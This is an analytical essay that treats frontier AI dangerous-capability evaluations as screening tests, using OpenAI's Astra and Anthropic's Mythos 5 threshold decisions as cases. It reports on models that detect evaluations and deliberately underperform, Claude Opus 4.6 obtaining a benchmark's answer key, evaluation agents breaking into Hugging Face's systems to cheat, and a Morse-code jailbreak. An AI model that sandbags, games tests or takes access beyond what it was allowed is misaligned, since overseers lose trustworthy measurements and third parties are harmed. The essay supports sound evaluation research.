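# Dangerous capability thresholds as screening tests: setting cutoffs, handling false positives and false negatives, and revising thresholds

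## How capability thresholds work and what a screening test is

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. These risks include help with making biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI research that becomes too fast for anyone to oversee. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with frameworks, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act now use these policies as a foundation, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

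The first common element METR finds in the policies is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, described in words, at which the developer should apply stronger safeguards. The developer judges whether a model has reached the threshold by running evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. The developer may flag a model that lacks the ability, which is a false positive, or clear a model that has it, which is a false negative. Doctors who screen for disease and clinics that check young children's development face the same two errors, and both have methods for building and correcting their tests. Whether those methods are useful for AI depends on how closely a capability evaluation resembles a screening test.

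### From a threat model to safeguards

Setting a capability threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what route, and what they lack today that an AI model could supply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an area only if it can measure the relevant ability and trace a plausible path to severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it with older tools such as those of 2021, and either too sudden or too permanent to repair afterwards.

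OpenAI derives two capability thresholds for each area from the threat model. Each is a sentence or two describing what a model would have to be able to do. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the danger from existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI also wants safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

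OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. These measure proxies, which are abilities that are easier to test than the one in the threshold and should rise along with it. For biological weapons, a proxy might be how well the model answers experts' questions about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI sets a cutoff score for each test in advance, which it calls an "indicative threshold." It treats a score that meets the cutoff as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. If the automated results leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive," which may involve expert attackers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies.

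Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance. OpenAI tests with the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to elicit its capabilities.

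In a separate step, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The group considers the scores along with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. If the automated scores stay below their cutoffs, the group may end the review at that point, so a dangerous model that the automated tests miss might never be examined further.

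OpenAI went through this whole sequence publicly in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, though it had not concluded that it had. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On August 18, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was also being cautious because, in a separate incident, agents running one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

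On September 1, OpenAI concluded from several tests taken together that its model Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the evaluators worried that some of the answers had been in its training data. They built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried it against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

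The perfect score did not settle the question, and OpenAI began changing its safeguards more than three weeks before the verdict. The framework allows for this, since it commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross the threshold. It is less clear that OpenAI did everything the framework requires. For Critical cyber capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI reports a partial halt, in which smaller training runs continued under stricter controls and the large run restarted on August 28, after the company had put new requirements in place but before it had announced a verdict.

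### The threshold, the cutoff and the action

In ordinary talk, "the model crossed the threshold" can mean that it has a dangerous ability, that it scored above some number, or that the developer has switched on stronger protections. Any one of these can be true without the others. The current frameworks from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic distinguish these meanings to different degrees. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and covers Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

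| | Capability threshold, paraphrased | What counts as a sign of it | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | With no human intervention, the model finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them; or, given only a broad goal, it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets | Preset scores on automated tests, then deeper study | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
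| Google: weapons uplift, level 1 | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to add expected harm on a severe scale | An "alert threshold", which may combine scores, expert opinion and other information | Assesses the model more closely and draws up a response plan; reviews the remaining risk before external release |
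| Anthropic: automated research | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or AI progress runs, or looks set to run, at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further | No fixed score; a reasoned assessment | Carries out its own plans for security, logging and outside review; recommends stricter measures to the whole industry |

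Google is the most explicit about the gap between the cutoff and the threshold. It sets the alert threshold low enough that a model triggers it before reaching the dangerous level. This safety buffer is there because capabilities may grow between full assessments. After an alert, Google must examine the model more closely and plan a response, usually stronger safeguards. If the examination finds that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risks are acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the original setting was a cautious guess, but it also means that the people who receive the alert can change the threshold that triggered it.

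Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed scores. Its original policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and GovAI recounts that the company promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now uses the levels only for safeguards it maintains for existing models, such as its "ASL-3 protections", which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and measures against theft of the model. For future capabilities, it found a list of controls too rigid and instead describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. It also concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

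A developer may act much as a threshold would require even when it judges that a model has not crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research then in force. But in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, similar to the one the policy would have required if Anthropic had judged that the model crossed the threshold.

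The November episode is odder. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic declares that it has met the current version of the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In documentation dated one day earlier, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, since one document concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. That seems right, because the wording of the threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. But if a company can meet a threshold by forecast, meeting it is closer to a medical prognosis than to a finding, and a test on a model could no longer detect it.

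### Screening and diagnosis

A screening test sorts a large number of people, most of whom feel well, into those who probably have a condition and those who probably don't. It has to be quick and cheap because so many people take it, and as a result it makes some mistakes. Diagnosis uses slower, more expensive tests to determine whether a particular person has the condition. If a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow on a mammogram, the woman comes back for further tests before doctors decide whether she has cancer. If those tests leave doubt, a pathologist examines a tissue sample.

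The target condition is what a test is meant to detect, such as breast cancer for a mammogram. The reference standard is the best available way to establish whether that condition is present, which for breast cancer is a tissue sample. In a capability evaluation, the target condition is that the model actually has the ability the threshold describes, and a positive result is a score at or above the cutoff. Comparing the result with whether the condition is present gives four possible outcomes.

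| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result (score at or above the cutoff) | True positive: a correct alarm | False positive: an alarm for a model without the capability |
| Negative result (score below the cutoff) | False negative: clearance for a model with the capability | True negative: a correct clearance |

Sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that the test flags, and specificity is the share of models without it that the test clears. Both depend on the test and its cutoff. If a developer lowers the cutoff, the test catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more of the harmless ones. To measure either, the developer must already know from a better source which models have the capability, so the reference standard matters a great deal.

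Someone interpreting a test result needs to know its predictive value, the probability that a positive or negative result is correct. This depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, which is the probability, before seeing the result, that the model has the capability. When a condition is rare, even a good test can produce mostly false alarms, because far more subjects lack the condition than have it. People often confuse sensitivity with predictive value, but a test that flags nearly all dangerous models may still be wrong about most of the models it flags.

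### Why developmental screening is the closest relative

Capability thresholds are more like the screening of small children for developmental delays than like a test for an infection. With an infection, the virus is either in the blood or not, and a good laboratory can find out.

At a routine checkup, a parent answers questions about their child, such as whether the child points at things, stacks blocks, or puts two words together. The clinic adds up the answers and compares the total with a cutoff for the child's age. If the total falls on the wrong side of the cutoff, the clinic refers the child to specialists for an evaluation that takes hours rather than minutes. The questionnaire alone is not enough to conclude that the child has a disorder.

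Child development is continuous, with no natural gap between children who are a little slow to talk and children with a language delay, so someone has to decide where to draw the line, and could have drawn it elsewhere. The same is true of the line between a model that is somewhat useful to a would-be attacker and one that gives significant help. Children also change as they grow, so clinics repeat the screen, since a child who passes at nine months may still show a delay at thirty months. AI developers have the same reason to repeat their tests, because further training or better scaffolding can change what a model does. Google checks successive versions of a model for material changes in capability to decide whether it needs a fresh assessment. In both fields, a positive result works best as a referral for closer examination. Google's closer look after an alert and OpenAI's deep dives serve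 roughly the same purpose as a specialist assessment of a child.

A child screens positive by doing too little, whereas a model screens positive by doing too much, so underperformance leads to different errors. A child who is tired or shy on the day may cause a false alarm, which the specialists can correct. A model that performs below its best may cause a false negative, and there may be no later test to reveal it. Poor elicitation is therefore more dangerous in AI testing than in a clinic.

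### How far the comparison holds

Developers seldom describe their frameworks in the language of screening tests, so the comparison needs justification. Of the three, OpenAI comes closest when it commits itself to evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is another name for the predictive value of a positive result. OpenAI sets no target figure for either. Google writes of early warnings and alerts, which resembles the language of screening, but it doesn't use the statistical terms.

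The comparison with screening tests is arguably already going out of date, because developers are putting more weight on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about the risk a system poses, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A committee that weighs such an argument is doing something closer to diagnosis than to screening. Google asks for a safety case when a model reaches a critical level, and Anthropic has built its recommendations around such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats them as the ideal to work towards before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues.

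But such arguments rely on findings that could be wrong in the same two ways. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the first claim in the argument about misaligned models is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The strength of this negative finding depends on the sensitivity of the evidence behind it, meaning how often that evidence would reveal such capabilities if the models had them.

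Another objection to the screening comparison is that evaluations sometimes show the dangerous ability itself, though this applies more in some domains than in others. When experts watch a model break out of a hardened browser, they are hardly relying on a proxy, and a false positive is hard to imagine. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for a biological weapon. The comparison is therefore most useful where the dangerous ability can't be tested directly, and for negative results in every domain, since failing the browser test would have been much weaker evidence about the model's ability than passing it was.

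Assessing models differs from screening children in other ways too. A screening programme sees thousands of children, while a developer assesses only a handful of frontier models, too few to estimate an error rate. The models also share training methods and often an ancestor. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model distilled or fine-tuned from one it placed below the High threshold, so a single false negative can carry over to a whole family of models. Unlike a toddler, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance. Finally, the two kinds of error have very unequal consequences. A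 false alarm delays a product and hinders honest users; OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defence. A missed case could lead to the kind of harm that OpenAI defines as starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

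## Stating what the test is supposed to detect

Before testing a model, a developer needs to define the target condition clearly enough that informed people would agree on whether a model meets it. The developer also needs a reference standard for determining whether the model does. Both are difficult for weapons thresholds, and medicine has long experience with the difficulty of establishing a reference standard.

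### How medicine manages without a perfect standard

Many conditions have no definitive test like the biopsy used to diagnose breast cancer. Autism, for example, can't be detected with a blood test or scan, so clinicians diagnose it by watching the child play and talk, interviewing the parents about early development, and comparing what they find with written criteria. To evaluate a screening questionnaire, researchers use that diagnosis as the reference standard. Ideally, several clinicians assess each child without knowing the questionnaire score. The clinicians can be wrong, but researchers can at least check how often they agree with each other.

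Researchers can also combine several imperfect tests under a fixed rule, which gives a composite reference standard. Young children with tuberculosis rarely cough up a good sample, and laboratories often fail to grow the bacteria from the samples they get, so researchers also look at X-rays, contact with an infected adult and response to treatment. If the rule requires only one positive finding, the standard catches most of the sick children but includes some healthy ones. Requiring every finding to be positive means that very few healthy children are included, but many sick ones are missed.

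Latent class analysis estimates how accurate tests are from how often they agree, without anyone observing the truth. Suppose a clinic gives everyone in a group two tests. The results fall into four cells (both positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement), which supply three independent numbers because the shares must add up to one. The five unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the base rate. Testing a second group with a different base rate gives six numbers and six unknowns, which is enough to solve for them all. But the solution holds only if the tests are equally accurate in both groups and make their mistakes independently. If both tests miss the same patients for the same reason, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

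This method is of little use to AI developers because they have few models to compare and their tests often share a weakness. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, it ran the expert testing, the uplift trials and some of the automated tests on the same early version of the model, with its safeguards removed. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions, but any effect would have skewed the results of several tests in the same direction.

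Whatever the standard, it must not depend on the test under study. If clinicians see the questionnaire score before they make a diagnosis, the questionnaire will seem more accurate than it is. Epidemiologists call this incorporation bias, and it can be subtle. In the 1990s, researchers evaluating new DNA-based tests for chlamydia knew that the old standard, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, missed infections. Some rechecked only the samples that were positive on the new test and negative on the old one, often using another DNA-based test. The recheck could turn an apparent false positive into a true positive but not the reverse, so it could only raise the new test's measured accuracy.

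Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold by weighing all its evaluations together, so nobody can later use the verdict to find out how good any one of those evaluations was. Old verdicts also influence new ones. Anthropic hadn't ruled out that some earlier models were past its lower weapons threshold, and it classed Mythos 5 as past that threshold partly because the model did well compared with them. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't independently check whether the earlier models had the capability.

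### Two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers known types of weapon. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel types of weapon.

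Anthropic explains CB-2 further in footnotes to its policy. The team using the model has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. With the model, the team could take an agent from design to release. If the best available AI models were those of 2023, it would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to do this. The weapon could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

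The definition of CB-1 is looser, though most large developers have a similar one. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that the industry body's member companies had converged on "non-expert uplift", which means that a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources they could use. The Forum recommends using this threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards, because information alone doesn't provide a laboratory or dangerous materials.

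The companies used similar wording but defined different target conditions. At the time, OpenAI compared a novice using the model with one using the tools of 2021, Anthropic's baseline was the online resources of 2023, and Amazon's was whatever other research and tools were publicly available. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's, even if both companies agreed on what it can do. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising as other tools improve, but the Forum thinks it may be too inflexible in the long run. Anthropic's current wording of CB-1 has no baseline. The Forum also acknowledges that nobody has settled what "significant" means, so each developer decides how much help qualifies.

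Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found similar problems in cybersecurity. They criticise vague qualifiers and missing baselines, and point out that companies often don't specify whether they are assessing a model alone or one used by a novice or an expert.

Small changes in a threshold's wording can decide whether a model meets it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now reports that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift and still not meet the new definition. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that models substituting for scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario.

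### Substitutes for an experiment nobody can run

A direct test of CB-1 would give the model to one group of novices, withhold it from a similar group, and count the working weapons each group made, but nobody could ethically run it. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, biological capability is also harder to observe and measure than cyber capability, and its danger threshold is less well defined. Developers therefore rely on knowledge tests, performance on subtasks, expert judgement and uplift trials, listed here from the weakest substitute for the direct test to the strongest, and roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

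Knowledge tests measure what a model knows about a subject, not whether it could get a novice through months of laboratory work. On a multiple-choice virology exam that includes images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.22. Several earlier Claude models also beat the experts, so the exam now does little to distinguish a dangerous model from one that is only knowledgeable, though a very low score would still be informative.

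In a subtask test, the model produces something, such as a plan for one stage of the work, which is then graded without being tried out. In one of these tests, the model designs DNA that could get past the safety checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic plans to retire this test because the automatic grading can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that wouldn't produce a functioning virus. These errors concern the subtask itself and are separate from any uncertainty about what the subtask implies about weapons.

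Expert judgement can cover stages that automated tests don't reach. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then rate how useful it was. For Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, meaning it added nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. If clinicians disagreed this much about whether a child had autism, researchers would want to resolve the disagreement before using the diagnosis to judge a questionnaire. The experts' feasibility ratings were also not independent, because they rated attack scenarios they had developed themselves.

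The thresholds are about how much a model helps, and uplift trials come closest to measuring this because they compare people who have the model with people who don't. But the participants aren't attackers, and they produce plans or do harmless tasks rather than carry out attacks. The trials are also often tiny. Anthropic's chemical trial for Mythos 5 had seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet.

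The Forum advises developers to combine many kinds of evidence because a single evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. In medical terms, developers have the components of a composite standard but no rule for combining them.

### The verdict on Mythos 5

Without a rule, close cases such as Mythos 5 depend on judgement. Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards, and explained its verdicts in a system card, the document it publishes with each major release. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, though it couldn't be fully confident of this. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 but was near the threshold, and that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

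The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from a harmless exercise. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. In separate red teaming, several experts reported that the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

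However, the model rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, and would carry out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic couldn't test whether the model's biological designs would work, and it gave less weight to impressive scores in general because it has found that AI does worse in real work than on well-defined tasks.

Anthropic added safeguards anyway. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

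### Do end-state thresholds favour "not crossed"?

One criticism of thresholds like CB-2 is that they bias evaluators toward concluding that a model hasn't crossed them. CB-2 describes an end state in which a team has completed every stage from design to release. To show that a model has crossed it, evaluators need evidence about every stage, but one weak or uncertain stage is enough to conclude that it hasn't. This is the stricter tuberculosis rule, which requires every finding to be positive. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five stages, that a model is capable of all of them, and that tests detect each capability 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of detecting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so evaluators acting in good faith would clear this dangerous model about two times in five.

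The Mythos 5 verdict only partly supports the criticism, because Anthropic cited weak ideas and poor judgement rather than a single missing stage. Good ideas and judgement affect the whole project and are arguably much of what a team would want from a world-leading specialist, so a model without them fails to meet a central part of the definition.

The treatment of the untested designs fits the criticism better. Anthropic lists its inability to validate them as a further limitation that compounds the model's weaknesses, but this is a gap in the evidence. A medical laboratory would report an unreadable sample as indeterminate rather than negative. The list of disqualifying weaknesses has also grown. When Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed CB-2 either, it repeated the two weaknesses from Mythos 5 and added two more, misrepresentation of published findings and poor calibration on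 technical detail. These may well be real, but every model has weaknesses, as does every human expert. If evaluators can decide after testing which weaknesses are disqualifying, they will probably be able to find some in any model.

The end state can't fully explain the different verdicts, though, because CB-1 also ends with someone using a weapon, and nobody has shown that a novice could do that with Claude's help. Anthropic treats its models as past CB-1 because it can't confidently rule out that they are. It was also uncertain about CB-2 but reached the opposite verdict, so the burden of proof seems to matter at least as much as the definition.

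The CB-2 verdict also had less effect on safeguards than one might expect. For a model past CB-2, Anthropic's current policy is to extend its existing level of protection to more uses, much as it did with Fable 5, and to work with policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. Anthropic recommends much stronger security against theft for the whole industry, but doesn't commit to providing it itself. It admits that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards.

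The larger problem is that the extra safeguards were discretionary, so the company could also choose to remove them. Zvi expects developers to act on an obviously risky model even if it is under a threshold, and to find a way around a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly. He would still like companies to honour their thresholds as written, because they are commitments.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

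A possible remedy is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would concern one bottleneck, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. Its trigger would be something a developer can measure, like how long a team using the model takes or how often a human has to correct the model. The developer would set the triggers before testing and commit to the safeguards each one requires. Partial evidence would then count towards escalation, and a developer who didn't want to escalate would have to justify that decision.

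A trigger set at, say, a tenfold saving in time would have gone off in the crop exercise. The teams finished in two days work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, though nobody timed a team working without the model. The idea isn't entirely new. In 2025 Microsoft had a medium level for models that give an expert some help with a known threat, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds may make sense for automated AI research.

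The main objection is that removing individual bottlenecks may not be enough to create the threat. An attack fails if any essential stage fails. With invented figures again, an attacker with a 90% chance at each of four stages and a 1% chance at the fifth succeeds less than 1% of the time. Further help with the first four makes little difference, but raising the fifth to 50% makes success fifty times as likely. Warning levels that treated every bottleneck alike would cause many false alarms, and much of the burden would fall on honest biologists. The Forum also warns developers not to view these capabilities in isolation.

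This seems to be a reason to choose the bottlenecks carefully. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend concentrating on critical bottlenecks, the hardest parts of the work, and abilities that let an attacker operate at a much larger scale. Jackson and colleagues would also recombine the pieces in a Bayesian network, a model of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the estimated probability of the others. They demonstrate it on phishing, which is common enough to provide plenty of data. For novel biological weapons, most of the probabilities would have to be expert guesses. Warning levels are probably still worth having, as long as an alarm leads to closer study and proportionate safeguards and nobody takes it as proof that the model can deliver a weapon.

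### A checklist, applied to CB-2

Gekker and colleagues argue that a threshold should correspond closely to the threat, be reasonably easy to measure, and be clear enough that experts can agree on whether a result exceeds it. They want any argument about its meaning to happen while the evaluation is being designed, before there are results. In practice, that means specifying the actor, the task, the baseline, the degree of help, and the evidence that would count for or against the threshold being exceeded. CB-2 already specifies the actor and the baseline well. The right-hand column shows one way to specify the rest.

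| | CB-2 as worded | A version evaluators could test |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes | The same, with participants who fit the description |
| Task | Design and deployment of a novel weapon, from start to finish | A harmless stand-in for each stage, plus a longer exercise that joins several stages |
| Baseline | The best AI models of 2023 | Two comparison groups using 2023 tools: similar teams, and teams with a leading specialist |
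| Degree of help | The model can "functionally substitute" for the specialist | Graders who don't know which team did the work rate the teams with the model at least as highly as the specialist teams |
| Evidence for a crossing | Not specified | The teams with the model reach that standard on the long exercise and at the hardest stages |
| Evidence against | Not specified | Teams that get the best out of the model still fall clearly short at a stage named in advance |

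Every team in the crop exercise had Mythos 5, including the specialists. The CB-2 threshold is whether a team with the model can match a specialist who has only 2023 tools, which is easier than matching one who also has the model. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams came out marginally ahead, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists. This small lead is weak evidence against the model having crossed the threshold, because the specialists had the new model too. Neither exercise included non-specialists with 2023 tools, so it remains unclear how much the task needed a specialist.

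Some results won't be evidence for or against a model having crossed the threshold, such as a design that nobody can safely build and test. A developer could then call the threshold undetermined and apply the safeguards until better evidence arrives, which is close to how Anthropic already handles CB-1. The threshold would probably have been undetermined for Mythos 5. Teams without a specialist did as well as specialists on one planning task, but red teamers found the model short of original ideas and judgement, and nobody could check whether its designs would work.

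## Measuring how often an evaluation misses or gives a false alarm

To measure the sensitivity and specificity of a capability evaluation, a developer would need a group of models with the dangerous ability and a group without it, sorted by a better method than the evaluation itself. Developers rarely report either figure, mainly because they don't have such groups.

Sorting models into such groups would be hard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract and evaluators have to rely on proxies. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) contrasts AI benchmarks with an algorithm that diagnoses a disease. Everyone agrees that the algorithm should find the disease when it is present and avoid false alarms when it isn't, in the population where doctors will use it.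 Most AI benchmarks come with no such account of what a correct result would be.

Even a perfect reference standard wouldn't help much with so few models. If a test flagged all ten models that had the capability, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. Developers can still look at the known ways an evaluation goes wrong and work out which error each one makes more likely.

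### Why evaluations miss capabilities

The best-documented cause of misses is weak elicitation. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that the same model, given better scaffolding by a project called Naptime, exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Any cutoff between 5% and 71% would have cleared the model under the first set-up and flagged it under the second.

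Like OpenAI, Barnett and Thiergart treat an evaluation result as only a lower bound on what a model can do. They allow that misuse poses an easier question, whether testers are better at eliciting dangerous help than attackers would be. Testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not outdo a state.

Evaluations sometimes miss a capability because testers stop the model too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, than usual. Their employer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the cybersecurity results in *More compute, more capability*. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's main cyber suite took models at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model completed a simulated network attack, which would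 take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a developer had set its cutoff at 8 hours, these models would have been below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

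Newer models gain more from a large compute budget than older ones do, so an evaluation with a fixed budget can become less sensitive with each generation. AISI found that extra compute helped most where a model could check its own work, for instance by running code. It also found that every model's performance on a benchmark of medical conversations levelled off within the usual budget. Small budgets may therefore cause fewer misses in biology than in cybersecurity, though neither study tested weapons-related biology.

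Refusals cause misses too, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends distinguishing the two. One way is to count refusals separately and calculate the score the model would get if it had answered those questions correctly. If a model refuses 10% of the questions and falls five points short of the cutoff, the developer can't treat the result as negative, because correct answers to those questions would put the model above the cutoff. Testers can also miss a capability because they don't think of the right way to ask. The Singapore agenda mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release.

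Finally, a model may detect that it is in an evaluation, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness, and deliberately underperform.

### Why evaluations give false alarms

A model can score well because it has seen the answers, either in its training data or on the web during the test. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information online. After improving its detection methods, Anthropic found 11 problems that a team of agents running the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still got eight right. The leaked answers had therefore made the score slightly too high, but the model could solve most of the affected problems without them.

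For a single agent, Anthropic found three more such solutions and marked them wrong without running the problems again. This can only lower the score, so it is cautious when a company is advertising a model's abilities, but on a dangerous capability test it could turn a correct alarm into a miss.

Models also cheat on evaluations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answer key, so awareness of being tested can raise a score as well as lower it. In a far more serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026, models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation and, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, obtained information there that helped them cheat. This made their scores on the affected tasks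 worthless, but the break-in was better evidence of dangerous cyber capability than the test would have been. Evaluators who throw out a score because of cheating should still consider how the model cheated.

In biology, the usual worry is that a model's book knowledge wouldn't get anyone through the practical work. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who has never used a pipette, a tool for measuring tiny amounts of liquid. They might measure badly or contaminate the tip, and learning such skills often takes months with experienced scientists. One reader replied that this was a very weak defence. The reader had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, and thought it wasn't hard to find people with both radical beliefs and a science degree.

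The disagreement matters for specificity, which depends on whom the threshold is about. If it is about complete novices, a knowledge test will flag many models that couldn't really help them. If it is about people with a science degree, as Anthropic's CB-1 is, more of those flags will be correct.

A test is saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum. AISI's cyber suite was becoming saturated by May 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the suite's longest tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens each. Once every new model scores above the cutoff, the test has perfect sensitivity and no specificity, so a developer learns nothing by running it.

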